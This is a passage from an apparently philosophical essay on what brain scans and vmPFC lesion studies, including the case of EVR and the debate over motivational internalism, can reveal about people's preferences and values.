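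Falk, O'Donnell and Cascio (2015), in *Self-affirmation alters the brain's response to health messages and subsequent behavior change*, found that people who had reflected on an important value had more activity in the vmPFC during health messages and increased their physical activity more afterwards. Cascio, O'Donnell and colleagues (2015), in *Self-affirmation activates brain systems associated with self-related processing and reward*, studied the period of reflection itself. Thinking about an important value in the future produced more activity in regions involved in reward and in thinking about oneself, and this activity predicted how much people's sedentary behaviour changed. This second study had 33 people in the group that reflected on an important value and 28 in the control group, but it lacked follow-up data for at least 13 of them.

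The accelerometers measured behaviour over weeks, so this is a harder test than matching a scan to a rating made minutes later. But the values people reflected on were mostly unrelated to exercise. If a woman's brain responds strongly when she thinks about her family and she then sits less, the change in her behaviour isn't evidence of how much she values her family. The brain response may show only that she was in a mood to take advice. Sitting less might be evidence that she cares about her health, but the accelerometer would have recorded that change without a scan.

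*Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value*, by Cooper, Bassett and Falk, also supports this reading. They tested whether later changes in behaviour were related to valuation or to thinking about oneself. During the health messages, they measured functional connectivity, the extent to which activity in different regions rises and falls together. People with greater connectivity among value-related regions reduced their sedentary behaviour more, while connectivity among regions for self-reflection made no detectable difference. Connectivity also added information beyond the average level of activity, but adding information beyond another brain measure is a lower standard than adding it beyond a person's past behaviour.

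Janine Dutcher and colleagues, in *Self-Affirmation Activates the Ventral Striatum* (2016), also found reward-related activity when college students made judgments about their important values. So thinking about what matters to us may well be rewarding. But the researchers learned which values were important by asking the students, so it doesn't follow that a brain scan could reveal what matters to a stranger.

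### How many people a study needs

Falk's group and Brosch's group both related differences in people's brains to differences in what they reported or did. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues showed that such comparisons can be unreliable in small samples. Using three datasets with about 50,000 people in all, they correlated measures of brain structure and resting connectivity with measures such as cognitive ability and mental health. The typical correlation was about 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

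They then drew smaller samples from the same data. With 25 people, a typical size for a brain imaging study, chance alone could shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same association. A study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 in a single region, and about 2,200 for a correlation of 0.06. It needs more if the researchers search many regions.

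Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 19 people, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to pass the usual significance test. If the true correlation were 0.1, every significant result would be more than four times the true size or in the wrong direction. The link between self-interest and the striatum in Brosch's experiment corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.65 at its strongest point, and the researchers didn't correct that result for the number of places they had searched. The true figure is probably much lower. Berns and colleagues also reported that people whose prefrontal activity differed more between sacred and other statements belonged to more organisations. They give an $R^2$ of 0.39, but their significance level fits a correlation ($r$) of 0.39, which would explain only about 15% of the variation among 31 people.

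Marek's results don't apply to every study of values. The main findings of Berns and Leszkowicz come from comparing each person's brain responses to different statements, and researchers can often detect such differences in a few dozen people. Brain responses during a well-chosen task might also correlate with values more strongly than scans of the resting brain correlate with cognitive ability, although one reason for doubt is that many task scans give inconsistent results when repeated.

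Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager replied in 2023 that researchers need fewer people if they combine many brain measurements in one model and test it on new data. With good data from young adults, they got replicable results for five of six traits using samples of 75 to 500. Marek's team then applied the same method to 64 associations in a larger and more varied group of children. With samples of 1,000 children, 31% of the associations replicated, compared with 14% for samples of 500 and none for samples of 75. Monica Rosenberg and Emily Finn had argued in 2022 for testing models on separate datasets and for scanning people during tasks that bring out the differences of interest. Scanning people during tasks seems more promising for studying values, since few people think about their principles while resting in a scanner.

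A larger sample makes an estimate more trustworthy, but it doesn't make a weak association strong. If a brain measure correlated with valuing health at 0.16, about 55% of the people in the top half on the brain measure would also be in the top half for valuing health. Learning that the walker was in the top half on the brain measure would move the odds that the walker was also in the top half for valuing health from even to about 1.2 to 1.

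## Preference experiments with brain-injured patients

Neuropsychologists study how brain damage changes what people can do. If people need the vmPFC to work out what they prefer, patients who have lost part of it should have trouble making choices.

### Inferring a capacity from its loss

The basic evidence in neuropsychology is a dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation is hard to interpret because the impaired ability may simply be more demanding. For example, someone with a sprained ankle may be able to walk but not run, even though both use the same legs. A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern, and a difference in difficulty can't explain both.

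Stone and Davies (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and the Philosophy of Mind*, use the dual-route model of reading as an example. Some patients can read aloud invented words such as "blim" but misread irregular real words such as "yacht", and others show the reverse pattern. This suggests that readers have one way of recognising whole words and another of turning letters into sounds.

The inference assumes that the two abilities rely on components that can fail separately, and that the injury removes a component without causing the rest of the brain to reorganise. If another region takes over, a patient may do well at a task that the damaged region used to perform.

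The philosopher Carl Craver uses dissociations to ask what a capacity contributes to a person's life, whereas researchers mostly use them to divide the mind into parts or to locate a function in the brain. In a talk summarised in Indiana University's *Lesions and Persons*, he calls his arguments "upward-looking" because they go from a missing capacity to the whole person. If a patient has lost a capacity but can still do something thought to require it, the capacity isn't necessary for doing that thing. Craver and the psychologist Shayna Rosenbaum apply this reasoning to people who have lost episodic memory, the memory of particular events in their own lives. They ask to what extent these people still understand time, reflect on moral questions and keep a sense of who they are.

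Kent Cochrane, known to researchers as KC, was one of these people. WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014) describes how a motorcycle accident in 1981 left him unable to remember events from his past or predict specific events in his future. When the neuroscientist Endel Tulving asked what he would do the next day, he said his mind was "blank".

KC couldn't picture his future, so his choices can help test whether someone like the walker must picture herself enjoying future health to give it weight. In 2012 Donna Kwan, Craver and colleagues reported that when KC chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, delay reduced the value of money for him about as much as it does for healthy people. So a person can apparently care about the future without imagining it, at least where money is concerned. This would be hard to learn from healthy people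 because they can do both.

### When everyday terms stop fitting

Wilkes (1980), in *More Brain Lesions*, argues that brain damage can make everyday psychological terms useless for describing patients, because "the labels themselves tend to disintegrate". Her main example is pure alexia, a dissociation in which people can write but can't read what they have written. Many of them can still read numbers. One patient, shown the letters DIX, could read them as the Roman numeral for 509 but not as a syllable. Wilkes thinks the question of whether he can read has no interesting answer, because the word "read" adds nothing to an exact description of what he can and can't do.

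People with pure alexia usually also lose the ability to name colours on sight, though they can still sort colours and say from memory what colour a banana is. The everyday meanings of "reading" and "naming colours" don't suggest that the two abilities would be lost together. Neuropsychologists can explain the link. We identify both printed words and colours only by sight, and the damage stops visual information from reaching the language areas.

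If the word "values" worked like "reads", there might be no fact about whether some patients valued something. This would be easier to reconcile with the surface account than with the layer account.

Wilkes proposes a compromise in which scientists are free to replace everyday terms when they explain human capacities in general, while the rest of us keep those terms to explain what particular people do, and to praise, warn or console them. But she also says that everyday explanations assume that people behave roughly as a normal, rational person would. That assumption is most likely to fail for brain-injured patients, so the compromise helps least with them.

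We should also be slow to conclude that a term such as "valuing" no longer names a single capacity. In *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, Craver (2004) argues that there are limits to the common assumption that we must treat a capacity as two if it depends on two mechanisms that can fail separately. If a patient still felt warmly towards her partner but no longer considered his needs, that alone wouldn't prove that valuing was two things.

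Preference is simpler than valuing, and researchers have tested whether it survives damage to the vmPFC. If a patient reliably chose A over B, B over C and C over A, there would be no answer to which she liked best.

### Patients who choose inconsistently

Early studies of patients with vmPFC damage mostly used risky or ambiguous decisions, so a patient might have done badly because she misjudged the odds. In *Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making* (2007), Fellows and Farah tested whether the damage also affects simple preferences, where nothing is uncertain. Patients with vmPFC damage produced more cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. In that study and a similar one in 2012, roughly 10% of choices by patients with vmPFC damage were cyclical, compared with about 6% for healthy people.

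In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) had people choose between real foods and checked whether their choices satisfied GARP, an economic test of consistency. Patients with vmPFC damage violated GARP more often than people without brain damage.

A general decline in thinking doesn't seem to explain these results. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues (2012) found that patients with vmPFC damage had erratic preferences, but chose as quickly as other people and judged what they saw just as well. This is a single dissociation, so the preference task may just have been harder.

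Healthy people aren't fully consistent either. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, had 33 people divide tokens between two accounts 108 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. None fully satisfied GARP, but the inconsistencies were mostly small. By Afriat's measure, the typical participant's choices would fit GARP if she were willing to waste 3.6% of her budget, compared with 52% for a simulated person choosing at random. The more inconsistent a choice was, the more active the vmPFC and some other value-related regions were. The researchers suggest that the brain's estimates of value vary from moment to moment, as its responses to sights and sounds do.

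This suggests two explanations for the patients' choices. Their preferences might be incoherent, so that no ranking of the options fits them. Or each choice might follow a ranking that changes more often than a healthy person's does.

### Why the same question has to be asked many times

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) point out in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* that we can't tell these explanations apart by counting cycles. Suppose four people choose between three chocolate bars, A, B and C, and see each pair once. The table gives invented probabilities for their choices, treating each choice as independent of the others.

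| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chance of a cycle | Could changing rankings explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | Yes |
| Unstable | 60% | 60% | 60% | 24% | Yes |
| Very incoherent | 90% | 90% | 10% | 73% | No |
| Slightly incoherent | 100% | 20% | 10% | 18% | No |

On average, the unstable chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but her choices often form cycles because she keeps changing her mind. The slightly incoherent chooser makes fewer cycles, but no mixture of rankings could generate her choices. She picks C over A 90% of the time and A over B every time. Any ranking that puts C above A and A above B also puts C above B, so if a mixture of rankings generated her choices, she would pick C over B at least 90% of the time. She does so only 80% of the time.

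The test that Yu and colleagues used generalises this reasoning. It assumes that every choice follows a complete ranking of the options, but that the ranking can differ from one choice to the next. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that a person chooses $x$ over $y$. A ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ must put $x$ above $z$. The rankings that fail to meet the first two conditions have a combined probability of at most $(1-P_{xy})+(1-P_{yz})$, so $P_{xz}$ must be at least 1 minus that amount. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

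$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1$$

For up to five options, a person's choices fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every such inequality holds. Researchers have to give people the same choices many times to estimate the probabilities.

### What Yu and colleagues found

The experiment compared 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. They chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. The researchers picked artworks and chocolates that people tend to like about equally, and gambles with the same expected value, because easy choices would have been a poor test of consistency.

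In each category, participants chose 15 times between each of the ten possible pairs of five items. They also chose once between each pair in a larger set of ten or eleven items, which let the researchers count cyclical choices as earlier studies had. A choice counted as cyclical if the person picked the item she had chosen less often overall. To stop people from answering from memory, the researchers shuffled the pairs, varied which side of the screen each item appeared on and, for nearly everyone, spread the experiment over two days.

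| Result | vmPFC damage | Other frontal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that ruled out a mixture of rankings | 0 of 39 | 1 of 30 | 5 of 60 |
| Cyclical choices | 9.93% | 9.09% | 5.71% |
| Randomness in a model of each decision | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

None of the patients with vmPFC damage showed incoherent preferences in any category. In 34 of the 39 tests, their choices satisfied every inequality. In the other five, the violations were small enough to be due to chance, though one was borderline. All but one of the significant violations in the other two groups involved gambles.

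Passing this test doesn't prove that someone has preferences. A person who tossed a coin for every choice would have probabilities of 50% throughout, which satisfy every inequality. The patients' choice percentages make it unlikely that they were choosing at random. For example, one of the four patients with the most cyclical choices picked each of his or her three favourite artworks over the least favourite all 15 times.

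To measure how variable the preferences were, the researchers used a drift diffusion model. In this model, evidence builds up towards one option or the other, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Only the size of the fluctuations differed between groups. The fluctuations were larger in patients with vmPFC damage than in either of the other groups, although the difference from healthy people was only just significant.

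Response times also fit this explanation. When patients with vmPFC damage chose against their own average ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people. Larger random fluctuations would make such choices faster, because the fluctuations can push a decision to the wrong threshold early. But the patients took only 1.9 seconds when they chose in line with their ranking, so a fast choice was still good evidence of what they preferred.

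The result for cyclical choices is less clear. Patients with vmPFC damage made more of them than healthy people, but the difference was again only just significant, and patients with other frontal damage made almost as many. Earlier studies had found the increase only after vmPFC damage. Yu and colleagues suggest that including gambles may explain the discrepancy, since other frontal regions are involved in decisions about risk. The evidence for an effect of vmPFC damage was stronger in individual patients. Three of the 13 made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people even after correction for multiple comparisons, while none of the patients with other frontal damage did.

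These findings are evidence against the theory that only the vmPFC lets people choose by value. If that theory were true, the patients would have had to rely on rules or learned responses, which often produce incoherent choices. But some rules produce coherent choices, so the experiment doesn't refute Hayden and Niv's suggestion that brains often choose without a common scale of value.

The patients' repeated choices settled whether their preferences were incoherent or unstable. The location of the damage couldn't have settled this, because both explanations predicted erratic choices after vmPFC damage. The damage did let researchers test the theory about the vmPFC, which they couldn't have done with any amount of behaviour from healthy people.

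For someone trying to learn what one patient prefers, the damage mainly makes each choice weaker evidence. Healthy people's single choices agreed with their own rankings about 94% of the time, or odds of roughly 16.5 to 1. Those of patients with vmPFC damage agreed about 90% of the time, or 9 to 1. If a patient made the same choice twice, and the two choices were independent, the odds would rise to about 82 to 1. So an observer can make up for the damage by asking again, and doesn't need a scan to discover that someone's answers vary.

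### Whether the brain compensates

The experiment shows that people can have coherent preferences after losing much of the vmPFC, but the region may still help make healthy people's preferences coherent. Half of the brain-injured participants had lived with their injury for more than ten years, so other regions may have had time to take over. Yu and colleagues consider the striatum and the hippocampus likely candidates. Activity in the striatum also rises with value, and damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, also makes choices more variable.

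Another possibility is that the vmPFC helps people repeat a ranking without helping them work out what anything is worth. People may choose the same chocolate bar again because they remember choosing it before. Healthy people's preferences would then look stable partly because they remember their previous choices. It is unclear whether this counts as having a more stable preference. Sticking to a remembered decision may be closer to valuing something than having a liking that happens not to change.

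None of this shows whether patients' lasting values become unstable. Switching between two chocolate bars that a patient likes about equally loses her very little, and is much less serious than being unable to decide from week to week whether her marriage matters. The experiments deliberately offered options of similar value, so a small amount of randomness could change many of the choices. The same amount might have no effect on a choice between a holiday and a child's operation.

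### Mixed results in other experiments

In *Economic and social values in the brain*, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) reviewed group studies of patients with vmPFC damage and found that the effects on simple choices are usually small and sometimes absent. Some studies found that patients cared less about delayed rewards than other people did, and others found no difference. Results for risk were also mixed, and one study reported that patients took more risks with losses but fewer with gains. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that patients' more variable choices may explain some of these disagreements, since small groups of variable people can easily give different averages.

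The review also found little evidence that the vmPFC is necessary for enjoying things. In one gambling task, patients gave normal ratings of how pleasant it was to win money. A large study of combat veterans found no greater loss of pleasure in those with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain. vmPFC activity rises when people enjoy something, but if people can enjoy things without the region, a weak signal there on a scan is poor evidence that a person doesn't enjoy what she is looking at.

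Damage to this area can improve some decisions. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) tested 16 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on one side, 33 healthy people, and one man, MJ, who had rare damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Participants chose one of two colours and then bet on whether it would win. Each colour had a 30% or 70% chance of winning, which changed without warning.

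MJ won £114, more than anyone else, while healthy people won about £14 on average. He didn't pick winning colours significantly more often than they did, but he bet more when his colour was likely to win. Healthy people tended to repeat the size of their last bet even when the odds had changed, and MJ did this much less. Yet he can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. One patient's result may not generalise, but his case makes it hard to describe the effect of vmPFC damage as a general loss of the ability to choose well.

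The menu may be difficult for MJ because dishes have many features. In *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison* (Pelletier and Fellows, 2019), 12 patients with vmPFC damage chose between invented objects with several features. The results suggest that people need the vmPFC when an object's value depends on how its features combine, rather than on each one separately. For example, someone might like anchovies and custard but not want them together. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) similarly conclude in their review, *Under construction*, that the vmPFC and other frontal regions matter for judging the value of complex options. If so, experiments with chocolate bars may underestimate how much patients struggle with decisions about jobs or homes.

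Another experiment found that patients' choices did not always match what they wanted. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* used outcome devaluation, the test that separates goals from habits in rats. Patients with vmPFC damage learned normally which actions produced which foods. After eating one food until they were full, they kept choosing the action that produced it, even though their ratings of its pleasantness fell normally. Someone who saw only their choices would conclude that they still wanted the food.

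Some patients may have wanted the food for later, but that doesn't explain why people with vmPFC damage keep choosing it more than others do. It seems more likely that they knew they no longer wanted the food but failed to use this knowledge when they chose. If other studies confirm the result, a doctor who finds such damage on a patient's scan will have some reason to trust what she says she wants over what she keeps choosing, although for most people choices are the safer guide.

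## Do patients who state moral norms but break them hold those values?

A patient with vmPFC damage can say that she no longer wants a food and keep choosing it. Similarly, some patients say what a decent person would do and then don't do it. Since 2003, philosophers have argued about whether these patients believe what they say.

### The case of EVR

The best-known of these patients is a man whom researchers call EVR. He behaved responsibly at home and at work until he was 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged his vmPFC on both sides. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and started an unwise business that bankrupted him. His marriage ended, another relationship soon failed, and he eventually moved in with his parents.

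He also had trouble with small tasks. Jasser (2017) notes in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* that he needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some days entirely on shaving and washing his hair. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case of a patient called EVR in 1985. He scored at or above normal on standard tests of intelligence, language and attention. They also asked him moral questions, some of which Fileva and Tresan quote in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*. In one, a man with no money steals food for his three starving children. EVR said this was wrong as a matter of principle, and that the man should have asked or begged for food. In another, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a shipwreck survivor who has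 nightmares after killing his companion for food. EVR said the psychiatrist was wrong, because his duty was to treat the man, not to judge him. EVR answered such questions without hesitation, and the examiners found his answers sensible.

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested EVR's social knowledge more systematically. Damasio later described similar results in a book about a patient he called Elliot, whom readers usually take to be EVR. According to *Descartes Error*, a set of teaching notes on the book, Elliot could still think of options, predict their consequences and find means to an end, and his moral reasoning was mature on a developmental scale. But Saver and Damasio had to press EVR to say whether a man should steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. After suggesting many solutions to social problems, EVR remarked that he "still would not know what to do".

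His body also seemed to react less than other people's. In 1990 Damasio and his colleagues showed patients emotionally charged pictures and measured their skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Patients with vmPFC damage responded less than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. In a later experiment, people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy people learned to avoid the bad decks and began to sweat slightly before drawing from them. Patients with vmPFC damage kept drawing from the bad decks and did not start to sweat beforehand.

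These patients still feel some emotions. Schneider and Koenigs report that one group of patients felt less regret than other people when a gamble they had rejected turned out better, while another group felt normal regret. The damage in the first group extended further to the side, which may explain the difference. In another study, patients reacted normally when researchers tried to put them in a particular mood. Patients can also be unusually irritable and angry.

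### Roskies's argument

Motivational internalism is the view that judging something to be right is necessarily connected to being motivated to do it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, strong internalists think that some motivation is always present, even if self-interest or something else overrides it. Externalists think that moral judgment usually comes with motivation but can occur without it.

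Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues against internalism, the view that moral beliefs motivate the people who hold them. If internalists say this is true of everyone, she thinks patients like EVR are "walking counterexamples", because they have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments but aren't inclined to act on them. Internalists could weaken their view, for example by saying that moral beliefs motivate people who are psychologically normal, but she thinks such versions are too weak to be interesting.

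Her evidence that the patients hold these beliefs is mainly what they say, while her evidence that they lack motivation is how they behave and how weakly their bodies respond. Her argument works only if the first is a reliable guide to belief and the second to motivation.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, explains how patients could hold moral beliefs without being motivated to act on them. On her model, people need the vmPFC to learn moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and damage in adults breaks the pathway by which moral thoughts normally activate the brain's emotional and motivational systems. She compares these patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones and still believe what they remember.

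Cases of early damage fit this model. Schneider and Koenigs describe JP, whose frontal lobes were abnormal from birth. He lied constantly, stole cars and got into fights, although his intelligence was average. In a later study, people with vmPFC damage from childhood endorsed more serious moral violations, including violence for their own benefit, than those injured as adults. This suggests that the region helps people acquire moral views. It doesn't show that adults who lose it still believe what they learned, since they might only remember the answers.

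### Whether the patients believe what they say

In a 2006 reply to Roskies, Michael Cholbi agreed that the patients understand moral concepts, reason well about morality and aren't motivated by their judgments. But he denied that this evidence justifies concluding that they have the moral beliefs in question.

Cholbi argues, among other things, that a person can reason from a claim without believing it. Someone might accept that selling people is wrong if enslaving them is wrong, yet have no opinion on whether slavery is wrong. Roskies answers that such a person couldn't say whether selling people is wrong, because her answer would depend on what she thinks of slavery. Patients do answer questions like this, and in the same way as other people. Cholbi could say that they merely suppose what others believe, but he would then have to explain how damage to the vmPFC turns beliefs into suppositions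 with the same content. Roskies's reply seems right. EVR also did more than recite a rule in his answer about the starving children, since he gave a reason and suggested what the father could have done instead.

Cholbi's appeal to conduct is harder to dismiss. We attribute beliefs to animals purely from their behaviour, and he sees no reason why a person's words should settle what they believe when their actions and feelings suggest otherwise. On his view, someone who believes a thing characteristically behaves as other believers do. Roskies argues that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is trying to defend, but if it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions.

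This reply defeats an argument that the patients can't have the beliefs, but Cholbi only needs to cast doubt on whether they do. A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel would have reasons to doubt it without relying on internalism. On his account, believing that theft is wrong includes being disposed to say so, to feel uneasy about stealing and to avoid it. A patient who is only disposed to say so would be an unclear case, like the teacher who says that girls are as good at maths as boys but doesn't treat them that way. Roskies's model fits a representationalist account better, because it describes stored beliefs that have lost some of their effects.

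Cholbi also argues that patients may be wrong about their own beliefs. Some studies found that patients had trouble understanding other people's minds, and he thinks a person can justifiably attribute a moral belief to herself only if she can attribute it to others. Roskies objects that Fermat could know he believed his last theorem without being justified in thinking anyone else did. She adds that the studies tested whether patients could tell how a social blunder would make someone feel. The same patients did normally on standard tests of recognizing another person's false belief. Later results mostly support her. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients do worst when a task involves someone's feelings, and often do normally when it doesn't.

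Roskies points out that some of the evidence that patients have lost emotions comes from their own reports. A critic who accepts these reports but rejects what patients say about their moral beliefs needs a reason to treat the two kinds of report differently.

### Whether the patients lack motivation

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine raised different objections in a 2008 chapter. They questioned whether the patients have the relevant moral concepts, and whether they make full moral judgments or only what philosophers call "inverted commas" judgments. A person who calls theft "wrong" in this sense means only that other people consider it wrong. Kennett and Fine also suggested that the patients might be motivated after all. Cholbi and Roskies both reject the inverted-commas reading.

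Kennett and Fine thought internalism should concern people's judgments about what they themselves ought to do in their current situation. EVR's recorded answers are about a thief and a psychiatrist. If he judged that psychiatrists should treat their patients, internalism wouldn't imply that he was motivated to do anything, since he wasn't a psychiatrist. Jasser has also found no account in which patients with vmPFC damage expressed their judgments as claims about what ought to be done.

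EVR's conduct is also weak evidence that he had no moral motivation. Greene and Haidt (2002) observe that frontal patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. Most of what went wrong in his life was bad for him, and someone who can't choose a restaurant may fail to keep a promise for the same reason. To refute internalism, Roskies needs patients with no motivation at all, but EVR spent two hours getting ready for work, so he seems to have had some motivation to go.

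Jasser concludes that the patients' problem extends to prudence and other norms, so internalists should restate their view to cover any judgment about what one should do, all things considered. But this doesn't obviously help them, because if EVR judged that he should go to work, all things considered, and had no motivation to go, he would be a counterexample to the broader view too.

Internalists could instead suggest that the patients' moral judgments are weaker and so motivate them less. Simple tests could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a patient says he should visit his sick mother but never goes.

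| Explanation | A friend offers to drive him there now | People he knows say such visits don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| He believes he should go but has no motivation | He has no inclination to accept | He still says he should go |
| He is only reporting what others think | He has no inclination to accept | He changes his answer |
| He is motivated but can't plan the visit | He goes readily | He still says he should go |
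| He judges only weakly that he should go | He may go if it is easy | He may give way |

Neither test is perfect, since he might accept the lift out of politeness or change his answer to avoid an argument. But neither requires a brain scanner, and we would learn more about his motives from the two together than from a long list of missed visits.

Some laboratory games come close to the first test because they require almost no planning. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with vmPFC damage gave less money to anonymous strangers than other people did, and returned less to partners who had trusted them. These results are better evidence of reduced moral motivation than EVR's bankruptcy. But they count against internalism only if the patients thought they ought to give or return more. If the patients thought it was fine to keep the money, their actions matched their judgments.

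In another game, patients were more likely than other people to reject an unfair offer, even though this meant getting nothing. Their irritability is a simpler explanation for this than a willingness to give up money for fairness. The effect was also weaker when the money was more immediate and noticeable.

### Whether their moral judgments are normal

Roskies's argument also requires that the patients' moral judgments be intact, and experiments published after her first paper complicate this. In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Damasio and colleagues asked people about imaginary situations in which they could save several lives by directly harming one person. Patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than others to approve of the harm. Marc Hauser, one of the researchers, stresses in USC Dornsife's *Moral Judgment Fails Without Feelings* that the difference was selective. He says the patients judged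 many other moral problems normally and differed when an action that most people find repellent would produce a much better outcome.

In a later study, patients also had weaker skin conductance responses when they approved such harms. In other experiments, patients were more lenient than other people towards someone who had tried and failed to harm a victim.

These findings don't show that the patients lack moral beliefs. As Fileva and Tresan point out, judging it right to save the greater number is still a moral judgment. But the findings make it harder to say that the damage left the patients' moral thinking unchanged and only stopped it from guiding their actions. Someone who is less disturbed by harming a person may be less motivated to avoid it and may also judge it less wrong. That would fit the suggestion that the patients' judgments and motivation are both weaker, at least for direct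 harm.

The evidence therefore supports attributing many moral beliefs to the patients, but their lack of motivation is much less certain than Roskies assumes. Whether they value what they endorse is a further question. On Kubala's account, feeling and deliberation are part of valuing something, but believing that it is good is not. EVR treated duties as reasons when he judged other people's conduct, but there is little sign that they guided his own. On the surface account, he had probably lost at least some of his former values.

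A layer theorist could say that EVR's values survived and the damage stopped them from having their usual effects, which is how Roskies describes EVR's beliefs. But EVR could instead have been speaking from memory, like Barak.

### A self that extends through time

EVR answered each moral question in a few seconds, but being a reliable husband or colleague takes years. Gerrans and Kennett (2010), in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, argue that research on single judgments leaves out an agent's ability to make plans, commit to them and act on them later, which is essential to moral agency. To do this, she must be able to think of herself as having a past and a future.

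Mental time travel is psychologists' term for remembering or imagining an experience from the inside. A woman who signs up for an exercise programme may imagine how she will feel in a year, and later remember why she signed up. Her commitment can then compete with her wish to stay in bed. Gerrans and Kennett think that patients with vmPFC damage can't use such memories and images at will, so they know what a person should do but have trouble turning this into a judgment about what to do themselves.

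One example is a patient with memory loss whom the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss treated. He asked her to sit in her supervisor's chair and advise on her own case. She sensibly recommended a disability pension and said she still should not drive. When she moved back to her own chair, she insisted she would return to work and would recover her former abilities within a year or two.

Fileva and Tresan think this may have been ordinary wishful thinking, which weakened when she looked at herself from outside. They don't accept EVR's trouble choosing restaurants as evidence either, because choosing where to eat needn't involve a moral judgment. He also had trouble choosing for the man with the dying wife, so his difficulty wasn't limited to his own decisions. In other studies, patients with vmPFC damage did answer moral questions about what they themselves should do.

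Fileva and Tresan's best counterexample is HM, a man with severe memory loss whom Suzanne Corkin studied for many years. He was considerate and had firm views about right and wrong. He said he was glad that what a doctor had learned from him had helped others. He also explained that he couldn't be a neurosurgeon, because blood might get on his glasses and cause him to injure a patient. He made this moral judgment about his own conduct even though he could remember very little of his recent life. KC would be an even better test because his impairment was more specific, but Fileva and Tresan know of no study of his moral judgment.

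Gerrans and Kennett argue that moral judgments can have authority only for moral agents, so anyone who makes one must be an agent. Fileva and Tresan also reject this argument. They reply that agency more plausibly depends on moral judgment. An agent must be able to make moral judgments and to guide her behaviour by them, so a person could have the first ability without the second. Even if everyone who lost mental time travel also lost moral judgment, this might be a fact about human brains and not about what moral judgment is.

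Emotions can also carry information forward in time. Zarpentine (2016), in *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect*, argues that Gerrans and Kennett overlook this and misinterpret the vmPFC research. In the card experiment, healthy people's warning response before drawing from a bad deck reflects earlier losses and influences what they do next. Similarly, someone who once felt ashamed of breaking a promise might feel uneasy when she is about to break another.

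In their reply, *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency*, Gerrans and Kennett (2017) give emotion a central place. They say that mental time travel requires a person to sample how alternative futures would feel. People who can't do this have less of a self to project into the future, and their moral agency can be impaired to different degrees. Both sides now agree that moral agency depends on feelings about more than the present moment.

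Gerrans and Kennett, in *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, also answer Fileva and Tresan. They accept that their claim applies only to real human beings, and they don't want to decide in advance whether EVR or HM is a moral agent. They imagine a judge with amnesia who still knows the law and decides each case correctly. One morning she wakes up in Malaysia and asks where her family is. She is told that she chose to divorce, give her money to her children and move abroad. She can understand this explanation, but the decision doesn't feel like hers.

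The judge seems able to make moral judgments, as Fileva and Tresan would expect, so Gerrans and Kennett's argument is more plausible as an account of valuing, which by definition lasts over time, than as an account of judgment. But a lasting value may not require much mental time travel. HM's concern for others persisted although he couldn't keep a continuous record of his life, and KC gave future money about as much weight as healthy people do. Gerrans and Kennett's argument still shows that an observer who wants to know what EVR values should look for commitments he keeps over months, and that more questions about thieves and psychiatrists would be a poor substitute.

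### What the brain findings added

EVR's family knew how he behaved before and after the operation, and what he still said about right and wrong. Philosophers have argued mostly about these facts, which the family could observe without knowing anything about his brain.

The brain damage explained the change. Because EVR was so intelligent, some people had thought he was pretending to be unable to cope, and Elliot's psychologist recommended psychotherapy. Eslinger and Damasio found damage in a specific region and didn't see the same problems in comparison patients whose frontal lobe damage was higher up or further to the side. This made it much less likely that EVR was pretending or had stopped caring about his work and family. It also made his conduct weaker evidence that he lacked those values, much as damage that silences people at dinner would weaken the case that Barak is indifferent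 to Abby.

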